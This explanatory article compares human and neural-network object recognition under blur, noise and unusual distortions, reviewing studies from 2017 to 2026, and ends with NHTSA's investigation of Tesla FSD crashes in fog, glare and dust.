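People learn to see from much lower-quality images than neural networks do. A newborn's vision is blurred, low in contrast and almost without colour. Adults see sharply only near the centre of their gaze and at the distance they are focusing on. But the photographs in ImageNet are mostly sharp, because photographers took them for people to look at.

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, tested whether this difference matters. They trained eight types of network in three ways: on clear pictures only, on a mildly blurred mixture, and on a strongly blurred mixture. They based the mild mixture on measurements of how out of focus things are when people make a sandwich, order coffee or walk about, and left 69% of its pictures clear. In the strong mixture, each picture was equally likely to be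 clear or to have any one of four levels of blur, the heaviest with a standard deviation of 8 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide.

Although none of the training pictures contained noise, the networks trained on strong blur were far more robust than the ordinary ones to all four kinds of pixel noise in ImageNet-C, a public set of artificially distorted ImageNet pictures. Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of the set's 19 distortions. Strong blur did not help with fog, frost, snow or reduced contrast. The networks also classified pictures by shape rather than texture more than 60% of the time.

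To find out what had changed inside the networks, Jang and Tong showed them striped patterns of varying fineness and recorded which produced the strongest responses. After blur training, the networks responded most to coarser stripes. That would explain the pattern of gains, because pixel noise is strong in fine detail, where these networks are now less sensitive, while fog and low contrast also weaken coarse structure. It would also explain why the networks remained vulnerable to worst-case changes, although somewhat less so than before. Unlike random noise, such changes can be adapted to whatever features a network uses.

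An earlier and smaller study found less benefit. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained networks, mainly AlexNet, on the sixteen Tübingen categories. Mixing blurred and sharp pictures throughout training made the networks about as tolerant of blur as people, but increased their preference for shape only slightly. Covering alternate squares of a picture with grey tiles preserves the overall arrangement of an object and barely affects people, but it greatly reduced the networks' accuracy, with or without blur training. When the pictures instead went from blurred to sharp during training, as an infant's vision does, the networks ended up with almost no added tolerance of blur, apparently because they lost it while training on sharp pictures at the end.

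That result seemed to count against the idea that the order of a child's visual experience matters. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, revived the idea by imitating other aspects of infant vision as well as its blur. They used published measurements of people from birth to age 25 to work out how sharpness and sensitivity to contrast and colour improve with age. They then degraded each training picture to match the network's simulated age, which advanced by one to four months with every pass through the training set.

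They smoothed each picture to blur it and mixed it with a grey copy to reduce its colour. For contrast, they split the picture into its Fourier components, the regular wave patterns from coarse to fine that add up to the picture. They then deleted every component weaker than a threshold, which was high for a newborn and fell with age. Weak components mostly carry texture, while the overall structure of a scene is mostly in the strong ones.

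On a collection of 1.5 million pictures, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape share of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version that aged fastest reached a shape share of 70% and was slightly more accurate, at 65.0%. The one that aged slowest reached 90%, close to the human share. A version in between reached 83% and lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, but it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under the heavier levels of noise, blur and artificial weather. The training pictures had no added noise here either. The weather tests covered rain, drizzle, snow and an icy window, but not fog. Lu and colleagues compared this network with people only on blurred pictures, so it is unclear how much of people's advantage in noise the training removes.

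Training with each of the three changes separately showed that contrast mattered most. All three together produced a shape share of 85%, contrast alone 73% and blur alone 41%. Contrast also accounted for most of the robustness, while blur or colour alone did little against noise.

This appears to contradict Jang and Tong, whose networks withstood noise after training on blur alone. The results may differ because Jang and Tong kept blurred pictures in the mixture to the end. In the infant-like schedule the blur soon fades, as it did for Yoshihara and colleagues, and the ability it produced may fade too. Sensitivity to contrast matures more slowly than sharpness, so its effect on the training pictures lasts longer, which Lu and colleagues suggest may partly explain its greater influence. If so, resistance to noise may depend on how much of the training takes place without fine detail, regardless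 of what removes it.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the order of the stages matters. A network trained on the same degraded pictures with the ages shuffled developed a weaker preference for shape than one trained on them in order from newborn to adult. But Mummadi and colleagues had already shown that a stronger preference for shape does not always come with greater robustness, so this result is weak evidence that the order protects against noise.

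Whether children become robust in this way is a separate question. Some who were born with cataracts and saw almost nothing until surgery have lasting difficulty recognising how the parts of an object or face are arranged. This suggests that early vision matters, but it isn't evidence about noise. Networks have also become more robust through training on far more pictures, without any imitation of infancy.

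### Feedback and repeated looks

The 2017 networks also lacked the brain's feedback from later visual areas to earlier ones. The Tübingen group had conjectured that people separate an object from the noise over it. Feedback could in principle help the brain do this, because a first guess about the object could influence how the brain processes the details.

However, feedback is unlikely to account for most of the gap the group measured. A patch of noise followed each picture to cut feedback short, and people still recognised 75% of the pictures at a noise width of 0.1. The patch may not have blocked feedback completely, but people kept a large lead over the networks with little time to use it.

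Calhas and Oliveira (2025), in *Deep Feedback Models*, built a network with feedback and compared it with the same kind of network without feedback. Their network processes each picture five times. After each pass, part of its output joins the picture as input to the next, and later passes count for less so that the result settles. They trained and tested both networks on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise.

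| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy in the heaviest noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 41.8% | 27.8% | 14.0 points |
| Without feedback | 36.3% | 26.0% | 10.3 points |

The network with feedback was more accurate at every noise level, and Calhas and Oliveira take this as evidence of greater robustness. But its lead shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 1.8 as the noise increased, so noise reduced its accuracy more than the ordinary network's. They attribute the shrinking lead to the difficulty of the task, in which all classifiers approach random guessing. With 1,000 categories, though, guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, and both networks were still far above that. Feedback seems to have improved object recognition in general, with little extra benefit in noise.

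Both networks had also trained on the noise they faced in the test. In another experiment, on photographs of the retina, Calhas and Oliveira trained the networks on clean pictures and added distortions only after training. They scored the networks on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Feedback helped when the pictures were too dark (0.663 with feedback, 0.623 without), but made the score slightly worse in Gaussian noise (0.691 with feedback, 0.701 without).

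Jang and Tong obtained a similar result with CORnet-S, a network of a different design that repeats processing within its layers. They compared it with a network that performs about as many steps in a single forward pass. After strong blur training, the two were almost equally robust. Robustness seemed to depend on the number of processing steps, regardless of whether the network repeated a layer or had more of them.

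Repeated processing may do so little against random noise because Calhas and Oliveira's network processed the same noisy picture five times. The random errors stayed in the same pixels, so the later passes added no new information about the object. A vehicle's camera does supply new information with each image, because the sensor noise is largely independent of the noise in the previous image.

Averaging *k* such images divides the noise by √*k*. In the 2017 experiment, people withstood noise about 3.5 times as wide as VGG-16 did, and reducing the noise by that factor takes about twelve images. A camera recording 30 images a second collects twelve in 0.4 seconds, while a car at 50 km/h travels between five and six metres. With those twelve images, VGG-16 could roughly match a person who saw a single noisy one. The person would also do better with twelve images, and averaging works only if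 the scene stays still or the software corrects for movement.

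## Repeating the comparison with larger models, 2021 to 2026

The networks that performed worse than people in 2017 and 2018 were trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. By 2021 researchers were training networks on hundreds of millions of pictures, many from the web. These networks handle noise much better, and the best now outperform people on most of the distortions in the original experiments. The results still depend heavily on the network and the distortion.

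### The 2021 retest

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures and collected 85,120 answers from 90 people. Twelve sets used the distortions of the 2018 study. The other five were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs restyled as paintings, and pictures whose shape and texture conflict. The task and the 200-millisecond display were unchanged. The main change was that several people judged the same pictures. In 2018 each person had seen different ones, so nobody could check whether people and networks failed on the same picture.

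The size of the training collection mattered most. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million pictures, was far more accurate than people on average over the 17 sets. It is a convolutional network, the standard design in 2017, which scans a picture with small filters. ViT-L, trained on 14 million pictures, was also more accurate than people. It is a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text, came close to human accuracy.

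Other approaches helped less. Of eight networks trained without labels, five did no better than ordinary ones. The other three handled noise well, but only because their training included altered pictures. The more strongly a network was trained against worst-case changes, the worse it performed under ordinary distortions, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

The best networks beat people on 12 of the 17 sets, including uniform noise, which had produced one of the widest gaps in 2017. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, conflicting pictures and blur. Of these five, blur matters most for vehicles because a raindrop or a badly focused lens can cause it.

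### Distortions that are rare on the web

The larger networks may have been trained on noisy pictures, like the noise-trained networks of 2018. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web pictures, for distortions like those in ImageNet-C. They easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed pictures. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a network was trained on such pictures.

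They then designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, each at five strengths:

- "Mosaic" replaces every tile of a picture with another photograph of similar colour.
- "Vertical lines" redraws the picture in short coloured strokes.
- "Glitched" shifts parts of the picture sideways and pulls the colours apart.
- "Luminance checkerboard" brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- "Geometric shapes" scatters up to 1,000 circles, stars and squares over the picture.
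- "Stickers" pastes up to 1,200 small patches of other photographs onto it.

To check that the new distortions were unfamiliar, Li and colleagues used a standard measure of the distance between two picture collections, based on the features a network extracts from them. The distance from the web pictures was about 70 for the new distortions and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also point out that networks score lower on the new set, but this is weaker evidence because they had set the distortion strengths so that either people or one of the networks would be guessing at the highest level.

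Nineteen students each judged 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the earlier Tübingen experiments, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The sixteen categories, some of them new, included cars and trucks, dogs, balls and fruit. Each student worked on only two distortions, so the "best person" in the table is the best of about six. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision networks and two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The "best network" is the highest scorer among the 18 models for which they list results by distortion. The last two columns show results for ViT-H, a large vision transformer, before and after extra training on these distortions.

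| Accuracy over five strengths | Average person | Best person | Best network | ViT-H before | ViT-H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
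| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Averaged over all six distortions, the leading network, EVA-G, scored 67.5%, against 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. Its lead over the best people comes from the last three distortions in the table. On the first three, the strongest network, EVA02, averaged 63.3% and the best people 64.0%, and at the highest strength of vertical lines people beat every network. Another choice of six distortions would have produced quite a different overall margin.

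The networks' success with stickers and shapes may not be reassuring for road use. These distortions cover more than 60% of the object at the lowest strength and more than 90% at the highest, and Li and colleagues suspect that the networks used the visible background. The background can help a network guess that a grey patch on water is a boat, but a network that relies on it could do badly with an object in an unusual place, such as a pedestrian on a motorway.

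Not every network trained on web pictures reached the human level. The very large ConvNeXt-XXL scored 54.8% overall, but the smaller ConvNeXt-B scored 42.3%, below the average person. A small CLIP-type vision transformer scored 36.4%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%) scored between the average person and the best person. Both date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

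The extra training, known as fine-tuning, tested whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information to be recognised, and they did. After training on over 336,000 distorted pictures, ViT-H outscored the best person on every distortion, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The scores before fine-tuning for shapes and stickers are doubtful, because a breakdown by distortion strength in the same paper implies about 12% for shapes and 45% for stickers. The scores before fine-tuning are the relevant ones for distortions that a manufacturer does not foresee.

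### Varying the distortion continuously

A year earlier, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) had concluded in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* that the gap between people and networks was larger than previously known. They objected that most tests use only a few fixed strengths of corruption. In ImageNet-C, for example, almost every picture with Gaussian noise has lost more than half of its visual information, so the test hardly covers mild noise.

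To cover the whole range, they needed a scale that was comparable across distortions, so they used visual information fidelity. It estimates how much of the information a person could extract from the original picture remains in the altered one. The amount of visual change, *v*, is one minus this fidelity, and runs from 0, when no information is lost, to 1, when all of it is. They chose the strength of each distortion at random from its full range and plotted accuracy against *v*, which gave one curve *h*(*v*) for people and a separate curve *m*(*v*) for each network.

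Two numbers then compare the curves. The first measures how much of the human performance the network reproduces, and the second how much of the network's performance lies above the human curve:

human-relative index = 1 − ∫max(0, *h* − *m*) d*v* / ∫*h* d*v*

superiority index = ∫max(0, *m* − *h*) d*v* / ∫*m* d*v*

Suppose people average 80% correct over the whole range, and a network is ten percentage points behind them over the first four-fifths and five points ahead over the last fifth. The area where people lead is 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the first index is 1 − 0.08/0.80 = 0.90. The area where the network leads is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and its average accuracy is 0.73, so the second index is about 0.014. A single average would not show that the network is more accurate only on nearly ruined pictures.

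Shen and colleagues collected about 70,000 answers on distorted pictures from 7,718 online workers, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, and compared them with those of 21 networks on 14 types of distortion. Under Gaussian noise, no network reached a human-relative index of 1 for accuracy, and the best three did better than people only where *v* exceeded 0.85. The gap between networks and people was widest for blur. On artificial frost, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an index of 0.52, which rose to 0.69 after retraining on around 12,000 pictures.

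Four kinds of random noise affected people almost identically, but when the noise was strong, most networks performed better with uniform than with Gaussian noise.

These results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues. The two studies used different distortions, and none of the networks that led in 2025 were among the 21 tested in 2024. Both studies included a small CLIP-type vision transformer, though in different versions, and people outperformed it in both. The studies also scored networks differently. A network can score 1 on Li and colleagues' human-relative index only if it does at least as well as people at every distortion strength. On vertical lines, no network in the 2025 study would have scored 1, even though the best one had a higher average than people.

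Better networks and unusual distortions are the likely reasons that networks outperformed people in the 2025 study. Viewing conditions cannot explain why the studies' results differ, because people had far more time in the 2025 study, which should have helped them. The results for uniform noise partly conflict, since the best networks of 2021 were ahead of people on average and those in the 2024 study fell behind over most of the range. But Shen and colleagues did not test Noisy Student or ViT-L. People did better than networks on blur in both the 2021 and 2024 studies, and blur was not among the six distortions tested in 2025.

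### Error consistency

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, regard agreement on individual pictures as a much stricter test of similarity than equal accuracy. The usual measure is error consistency, which shows how far two observers err on the same pictures beyond what chance would give:

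κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the fraction of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and *p*ₑ is the fraction to expect if their errors were unrelated.

Suppose a person and a network each label the same 100 photographs, and each gets 80 right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 photographs and both wrong on about 4, so the expected agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.68. If they are actually both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.84, and κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.5. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for equally accurate observers, a κ of 0.5 is what we would get if the network copied the person's result on half the photographs and was independent on the rest.

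A high value can be a disadvantage in a car where a driver supervises the software and can take over. In this example, both fail on 12 photographs in 100, compared with 4 if their errors were unrelated. But unrelated errors are harder for the driver to anticipate, because the software will sometimes fail on things that look clear to the driver.

In the LAION-C experiment, error consistency between people and networks ranged from 0 to 0.4, although a figure caption gives 0.15 to 0.45. If a person and a network each classified 80 of 100 images correctly, a consistency of 0.4 would mean that about 10 of each one's 20 errors were on the same images. Li and colleagues conclude that the best networks match human accuracy in a different way from people.

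The difference in accuracy alone, however, explains part of the low consistency. If a person gets 60 of 100 photographs right and a network gets 90, κ cannot exceed 0.29, even if the person also misjudges all ten photographs that the network misjudges. On the luminance checkerboard, where the best network scored 98.6% and the average person 53.1%, the same calculation gives a maximum κ of about 0.03. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) likewise attributes low values in earlier work at least partly to unequal accuracy. The 2025 figures also cannot be compared with the consistency between people, because only one person judged each picture.

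In the 2021 data, people agreed with each other on which pictures were hard much more than networks agreed with people. More accurate networks also made more human-like errors on the five image sets where people were more accurate than the networks, but not on the twelve where the best networks were more accurate than people. The ceiling on agreement probably explains some of this difference, because extra accuracy moves a network closer to human accuracy when it is below it and further away when it is above it.

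Klein and colleagues reanalysed these data with confidence intervals, which earlier studies had left out. The gap between people and networks remained, but many of the differences between networks were no longer supported, because even with 400 trials the interval is about 0.2 wide.

### Whether models fail as people do

Three studies from 2026 re-examined the Tübingen data with finer methods. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how difficult people had found them, and excluded those where people were only guessing. They then compared error consistency and a second measure, how often two observers give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

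Vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text, made the most human-like errors under moderate distortion and matched vision transformers under severe distortion. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers did. Under severe blur and uniform noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people (κ) dropped almost to zero, but κ is bound to be near zero for a network that gets nearly everything wrong. No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

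People and networks also differ in the direction of their mistakes. An observer may often mistake cats for dogs but seldom dogs for cats. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, looked for this kind of imbalance in all 120 pairs of sixteen categories. People showed some imbalance in 71% of pairs and networks in 54%, but the average imbalance was more than three times as large in networks (0.141 against 0.042). The imbalance in networks is a milder form of the collapse of 2017, when networks called almost every noisy picture a bottle.

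Training on noise reduced the imbalance to the human level or below, but the confusions were still spread over fewer pairs than in people. One stray answer can make a pair lopsided, so the count of pairs is not very reliable. The finding that networks' confusions are more lopsided overall than people's is more reliable, and Caglar and colleagues replicated it with 15 newer networks, including vision transformers.

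Concentrated errors are easier for engineers to find, because a few confusions account for most of them. But if the model tends to classify pedestrians as something else, the vehicle will make that error repeatedly in the same conditions.

In *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, the same researchers (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) studied how suddenly recognition breaks down. They used each observer's confusions to infer how much information about the object the answers must preserve to keep errors below a given level. This trade-off between information and error changed gradually in people but had abrupt transitions in most networks. CLIP was about as accurate as people in the matched conditions, but its trade-off still changed more abruptly. Vision transformers did not differ measurably from people in this respect. This analysis relies on tables of answers, so it is indirect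 evidence of how a network would respond as fog gradually thickened.

### Fair comparisons and newer models

Even a large difference between people and machines can come from how researchers set up the test. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped and coarsened photographs until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who succeeded fell by 71 percentage points, while machine accuracy on the same crops fell by only 14. This looked like a basic difference in how people and machines recognise objects. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, repeated the procedure with crops chosen by what a network could recognise, and the network's score fell by 99 points. The network was just as sensitive as people to the loss of small details, though it relied on different ones.

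Funke and colleagues advise researchers to make conditions as equal as possible for people and machines and to state the differences that remain. A result holds only for the tasks and pictures tested. They also warn against assuming that a machine that succeeds at a task works the way a person does, or that a mechanism is necessary because one network that uses it did well.

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much viewing conditions affect the comparison between people and current models. They had 153 people and 20 vision-language models answer questions about pictures, such as where one object is in relation to another. The main part had 960 questions with two possible answers each. People got 66.9% right when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had as much time as they wanted. Thirteen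 of the 20 models beat people in the first condition, and six, including GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, beat them in the second.

How the seven models compared with people depended entirely on the conditions under which the people were tested. This matters for the 2021 and 2024 results because both experiments used brief displays. Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first, letting people look at their own pace, giving people and models the same answer options, and allowing people to zoom in when small details matter. Few published comparisons describe their test conditions well enough for readers to judge the results. Of 101 reports on tests of this kind, 52 gave no human result, and only one stated a time limit.

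The pictures in this experiment had no added noise or fog, so it does not show whether the newest models cope with bad conditions better than people. On these ordinary pictures, the majority answer of people with unlimited time was right for 518 questions. Only two of those questions were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models. Most of the questions that those models got right and people got wrong came from three sets, at least some of which involve small targets in large pictures.

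People still do much better than models on some tasks. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether an observer can recognise a whole that is visible only in the arrangement of smaller parts. On the same 60 pictures, two people averaged 66.7%, while GPT-5.5, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5V-Turbo scored between 18% and 30%. Two people are a very small sample, and on one type of picture the best model beat the human average. Still, the result fits the older finding that people are better with sketches and silhouettes, where recognition depends on the overall arrangement.

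### From photographs to the road

None of these experiments tested a network that drives a car. The best-performing networks in 2025 were among the largest in the comparison, and smaller networks from the same families scored below the average person. Manufacturers often have to use smaller networks, because a driving network has to process several camera streams many times a second on a computer that fits in the vehicle. But a driving network can also specialise in roads and combine successive images, so it could perform better or worse than these scores suggest.

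The objects in the photographs were also large. A woman 1.65 metres tall and a hundred metres away spans slightly less than one degree of the visual field. A camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over 60 degrees would record her as about 30 pixels tall, whereas the leading network of 2025 received whole pictures 560 pixels across, in which the object was usually prominent. The new categories did not include "person" either. The small targets that Kang and colleagues used are not a good substitute, because people saw them at a fixed size on a screen, and a driver looking at a real road is not limited by a screen's sharpness. On one set of such pictures people scored 60.6%, when guessing would give 50%, although an earlier study had reported nearly 99%.

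A vehicle should also notice when its view has become poor. *DistortBench* (2026) tested whether people and vision-language models could name the distortion in a picture. By majority vote, three people identified Gaussian blur every time but white noise only 37.5% of the time. They recognised the smearing left by noise removal in 83% of cases, while the models averaged 26%. Evidently, people or models that recognise objects well through a distortion may still be unable to tell that the distortion is there.

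Rare failures are the hardest to test in this way. ViT-H classified 99.8% of undistorted pictures correctly, which is one error in 500. At the 1,800 decisions an hour used earlier, that would be 3.6 errors an hour. A network could classify all of the roughly 131,000 pictures in LAION-C correctly and still have a true error rate as high as one in 44,000, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that it errs no more than once in ten million, the figure the Five AI chart gives for people, would take about 30 million pictures without a mistake.

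## Cameras in glare, fog and dust: the US investigation of Tesla

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating nine crashes that happened in fog, glare or dust, conditions the laboratory comparisons hardly covered. All nine involved Teslas running Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. FSD relies entirely on cameras. NHTSA mainly wants to know whether the system detects when its camera images are no longer clear enough, and whether it then warns the driver in time.

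### What fog and low sun do to an image

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight towards it. If an object of brightness *J* is at distance *d*, and the fog itself has brightness *A*, the camera records

*I* = *J*e^(−β*d*) + *A*(1 − e^(−β*d*)),

where β is larger for denser fog. The second term is the same for a pedestrian and for whatever is just behind her, so the contrast between them shrinks by the factor e^(−β*d*). Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. When visibility is 100 metres, a woman 30 metres away keeps 41% of her contrast, and at 60 metres she keeps 17%. Suppose her coat differs from the background by 40 of a camera's 256 brightness levels in clear air. At 100 metres the difference is two levels, which random sensor noise can easily hide. Software can stretch the contrast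 again, but this amplifies the noise as well.

Low sun saturates some camera pixels, so they record the maximum value whatever is in front of them, and no classifier can recover an object from those pixels. Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and on a dirty windscreen, which spreads a pale haze over the rest of the image. Dust acts much like fog but comes in patches, and a vehicle ahead can throw it up within a second or two. Raindrops on the glass bend the light and blur whatever lies behind them.

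*Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from NHTSA to Tesla, limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. The agency notes that wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure settings with some bright light.

Fog has little effect on automotive radar, because the waves are typically about 4 millimetres long, several hundred times the width of a fog droplet, and pass the droplets almost undisturbed. Sunlight does not interfere with radar either. But radar is weak at determining direction. The beam of an antenna of width *D* spreads over an angle of roughly λ/*D*, where λ is the wavelength. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.04 radians, or 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. A simple radar may therefore fail to distinguish a car stopped in the lane from one on the hard shoulder,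 or from a sign above the road. Newer radars with many more antennas separate objects better.

Lidar locates objects far more precisely and works in the dark because it supplies its own light. But its wavelength is shorter than the width of a fog droplet, so fog scatters it about as strongly as visible light, and each pulse crosses the fog twice. In the example above, the echo from 60 metres would be only about 3% as strong as in clear air. Lidar can partly compensate by using the arrival time of each echo to distinguish nearby droplets from the object behind them. In dense fog, though, radar is the most useful addition to a camera.

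### Detection scores in bad weather

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, were among the first to measure how much image distortions worsen object detection on road scenes. They applied the distortions of ImageNet-C to three collections of photographs, one of them from city streets, and standard detectors kept only 30% to 60% of their original score. On the street scenes, a common detector kept about a third. Adding pictures restyled as paintings to its training data raised that to nearly half. The artificial fog in these tests covers the whole picture and does not thicken with distance, so it probably hides distant objects less than real fog would.

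*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent test of networks that combine images from six cameras around a car into one overhead map. It scores networks from 0 to 1 on how well they find objects and estimate their position, size and speed. The table gives results for two of these networks, averaged over three strengths of each simulated condition.

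| | DETR3D | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.422 | 0.517 |
| Too bright | 0.400 | 0.418 |
| Fog | 0.391 | 0.407 |
| Dark | 0.279 | 0.252 |
| Snow | 0.191 | 0.186 |

BEVFormer scored clearly higher than DETR3D on the original images, but nearly all of its lead disappeared in fog, and it did slightly worse than DETR3D in darkness and snow. Its score fell by 21% in fog and 64% in snow. A manufacturer comparing the two only in good conditions would learn little about which is more reliable in fog, darkness or snow.

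The two networks date from 2021 and 2022, and Tesla's cars use neither. Brightening an image is also a poor imitation of the sun shining into a lens. The benchmark shows that good scores in clear weather do not guarantee good scores in bad weather, but it does not measure how FSD performs in either.

### The nine crashes

Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. The rule applies if someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). Four such reports led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation in October 2024. The crashes happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and one killed a pedestrian (Fortune, 2024).

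On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. By then it had identified nine crashes, in which one person was killed and one injured. It learned of seven from the mandatory reports or the press, and of the other two from Tesla. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which opened the new phase, estimates that the case covers 3,203,754 vehicles. This is the number of cars with the system, and nobody has established that all of them share a fault.

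NHTSA alleges that FSD fails to detect when its cameras' view has deteriorated and fails to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

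Tesla created its camera-monitoring software, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not file its report until 27 June 2024. It started work on an update to the software the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, and Tesla apparently expected no difference in the other six. NHTSA is concerned about both versions of the software, and in March it still did not know which cars had received the update or when.

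Nobody can calculate a crash rate from these numbers without knowing how far FSD has driven in fog, glare and dust, and in its letter NHTSA asks Tesla only for monthly mileage by driving mode and model. The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes with FSD uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Lambert found that Tesla withholds the description of events in almost all of its crash reports, so outsiders can't easily fill the gap. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the industry's total, but its cars probably drive more miles with systems like FSD than any other maker's, so the large total does not by itself show that they are more dangerous.

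The sample also leaves out software failures that the driver corrected. If FSD missed a car in the fog and the driver braked in time, there was no crash to report. In all nine cases, both the software and the supervising driver failed.

### Noticing that the camera cannot see

Software that monitors visibility is itself a classifier, with the categories "good enough" and "degraded". If it reports degraded visibility on a clear road (a false positive), it slows the car or alarms the driver. If it misses degraded visibility (a false negative), the car keeps driving when its cameras can detect very little.

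NHTSA asked Tesla for the figures needed to judge how it balances the two errors: the thresholds, the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions, and the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust, for two versions of the monitoring software. It also asked about every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether any of them made the system miss more real hazards. Complaints about phantom braking give engineers a reason to raise the threshold, but the harm from raising it appears only in the rare conditions where the warning matters.

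A simpler monitor would check for a drop in the main classifier's certainty, but the certainty of the 2018 Tübingen networks sometimes rose again as the noise increased.

Even a correct warning can come too late. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the car needs about 97 metres to stop from 100 km/h. That is nearly all of the visible road in the fog described above. If the driver was relying on the system and takes 3 seconds to react, the distance grows to about 138 metres. The alert has to come when the car enters the fog, because by the time an obstacle appears there is too little room to stop. NHTSA asked for the time from when an obscured stretch comes into view to its recognition, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to the system switching off.

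In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked for the reasons and any safety tests. The agency also asked whether fifteen public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, were accurate. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video about its problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that the system had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

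### "Radar Saves Us"

The fourth request in the July letter concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had given to NHTSA during the earlier phase. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the monitoring software and to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA asked for all related messages, technical reports and test records.

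The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects what cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess, but the title is weak evidence for it. An engineer might have written the document to argue for keeping radar, or to describe a few incidents in which radar helped, and neither would show how often radar helps or causes false alarms. The test records would be much more informative than the title.

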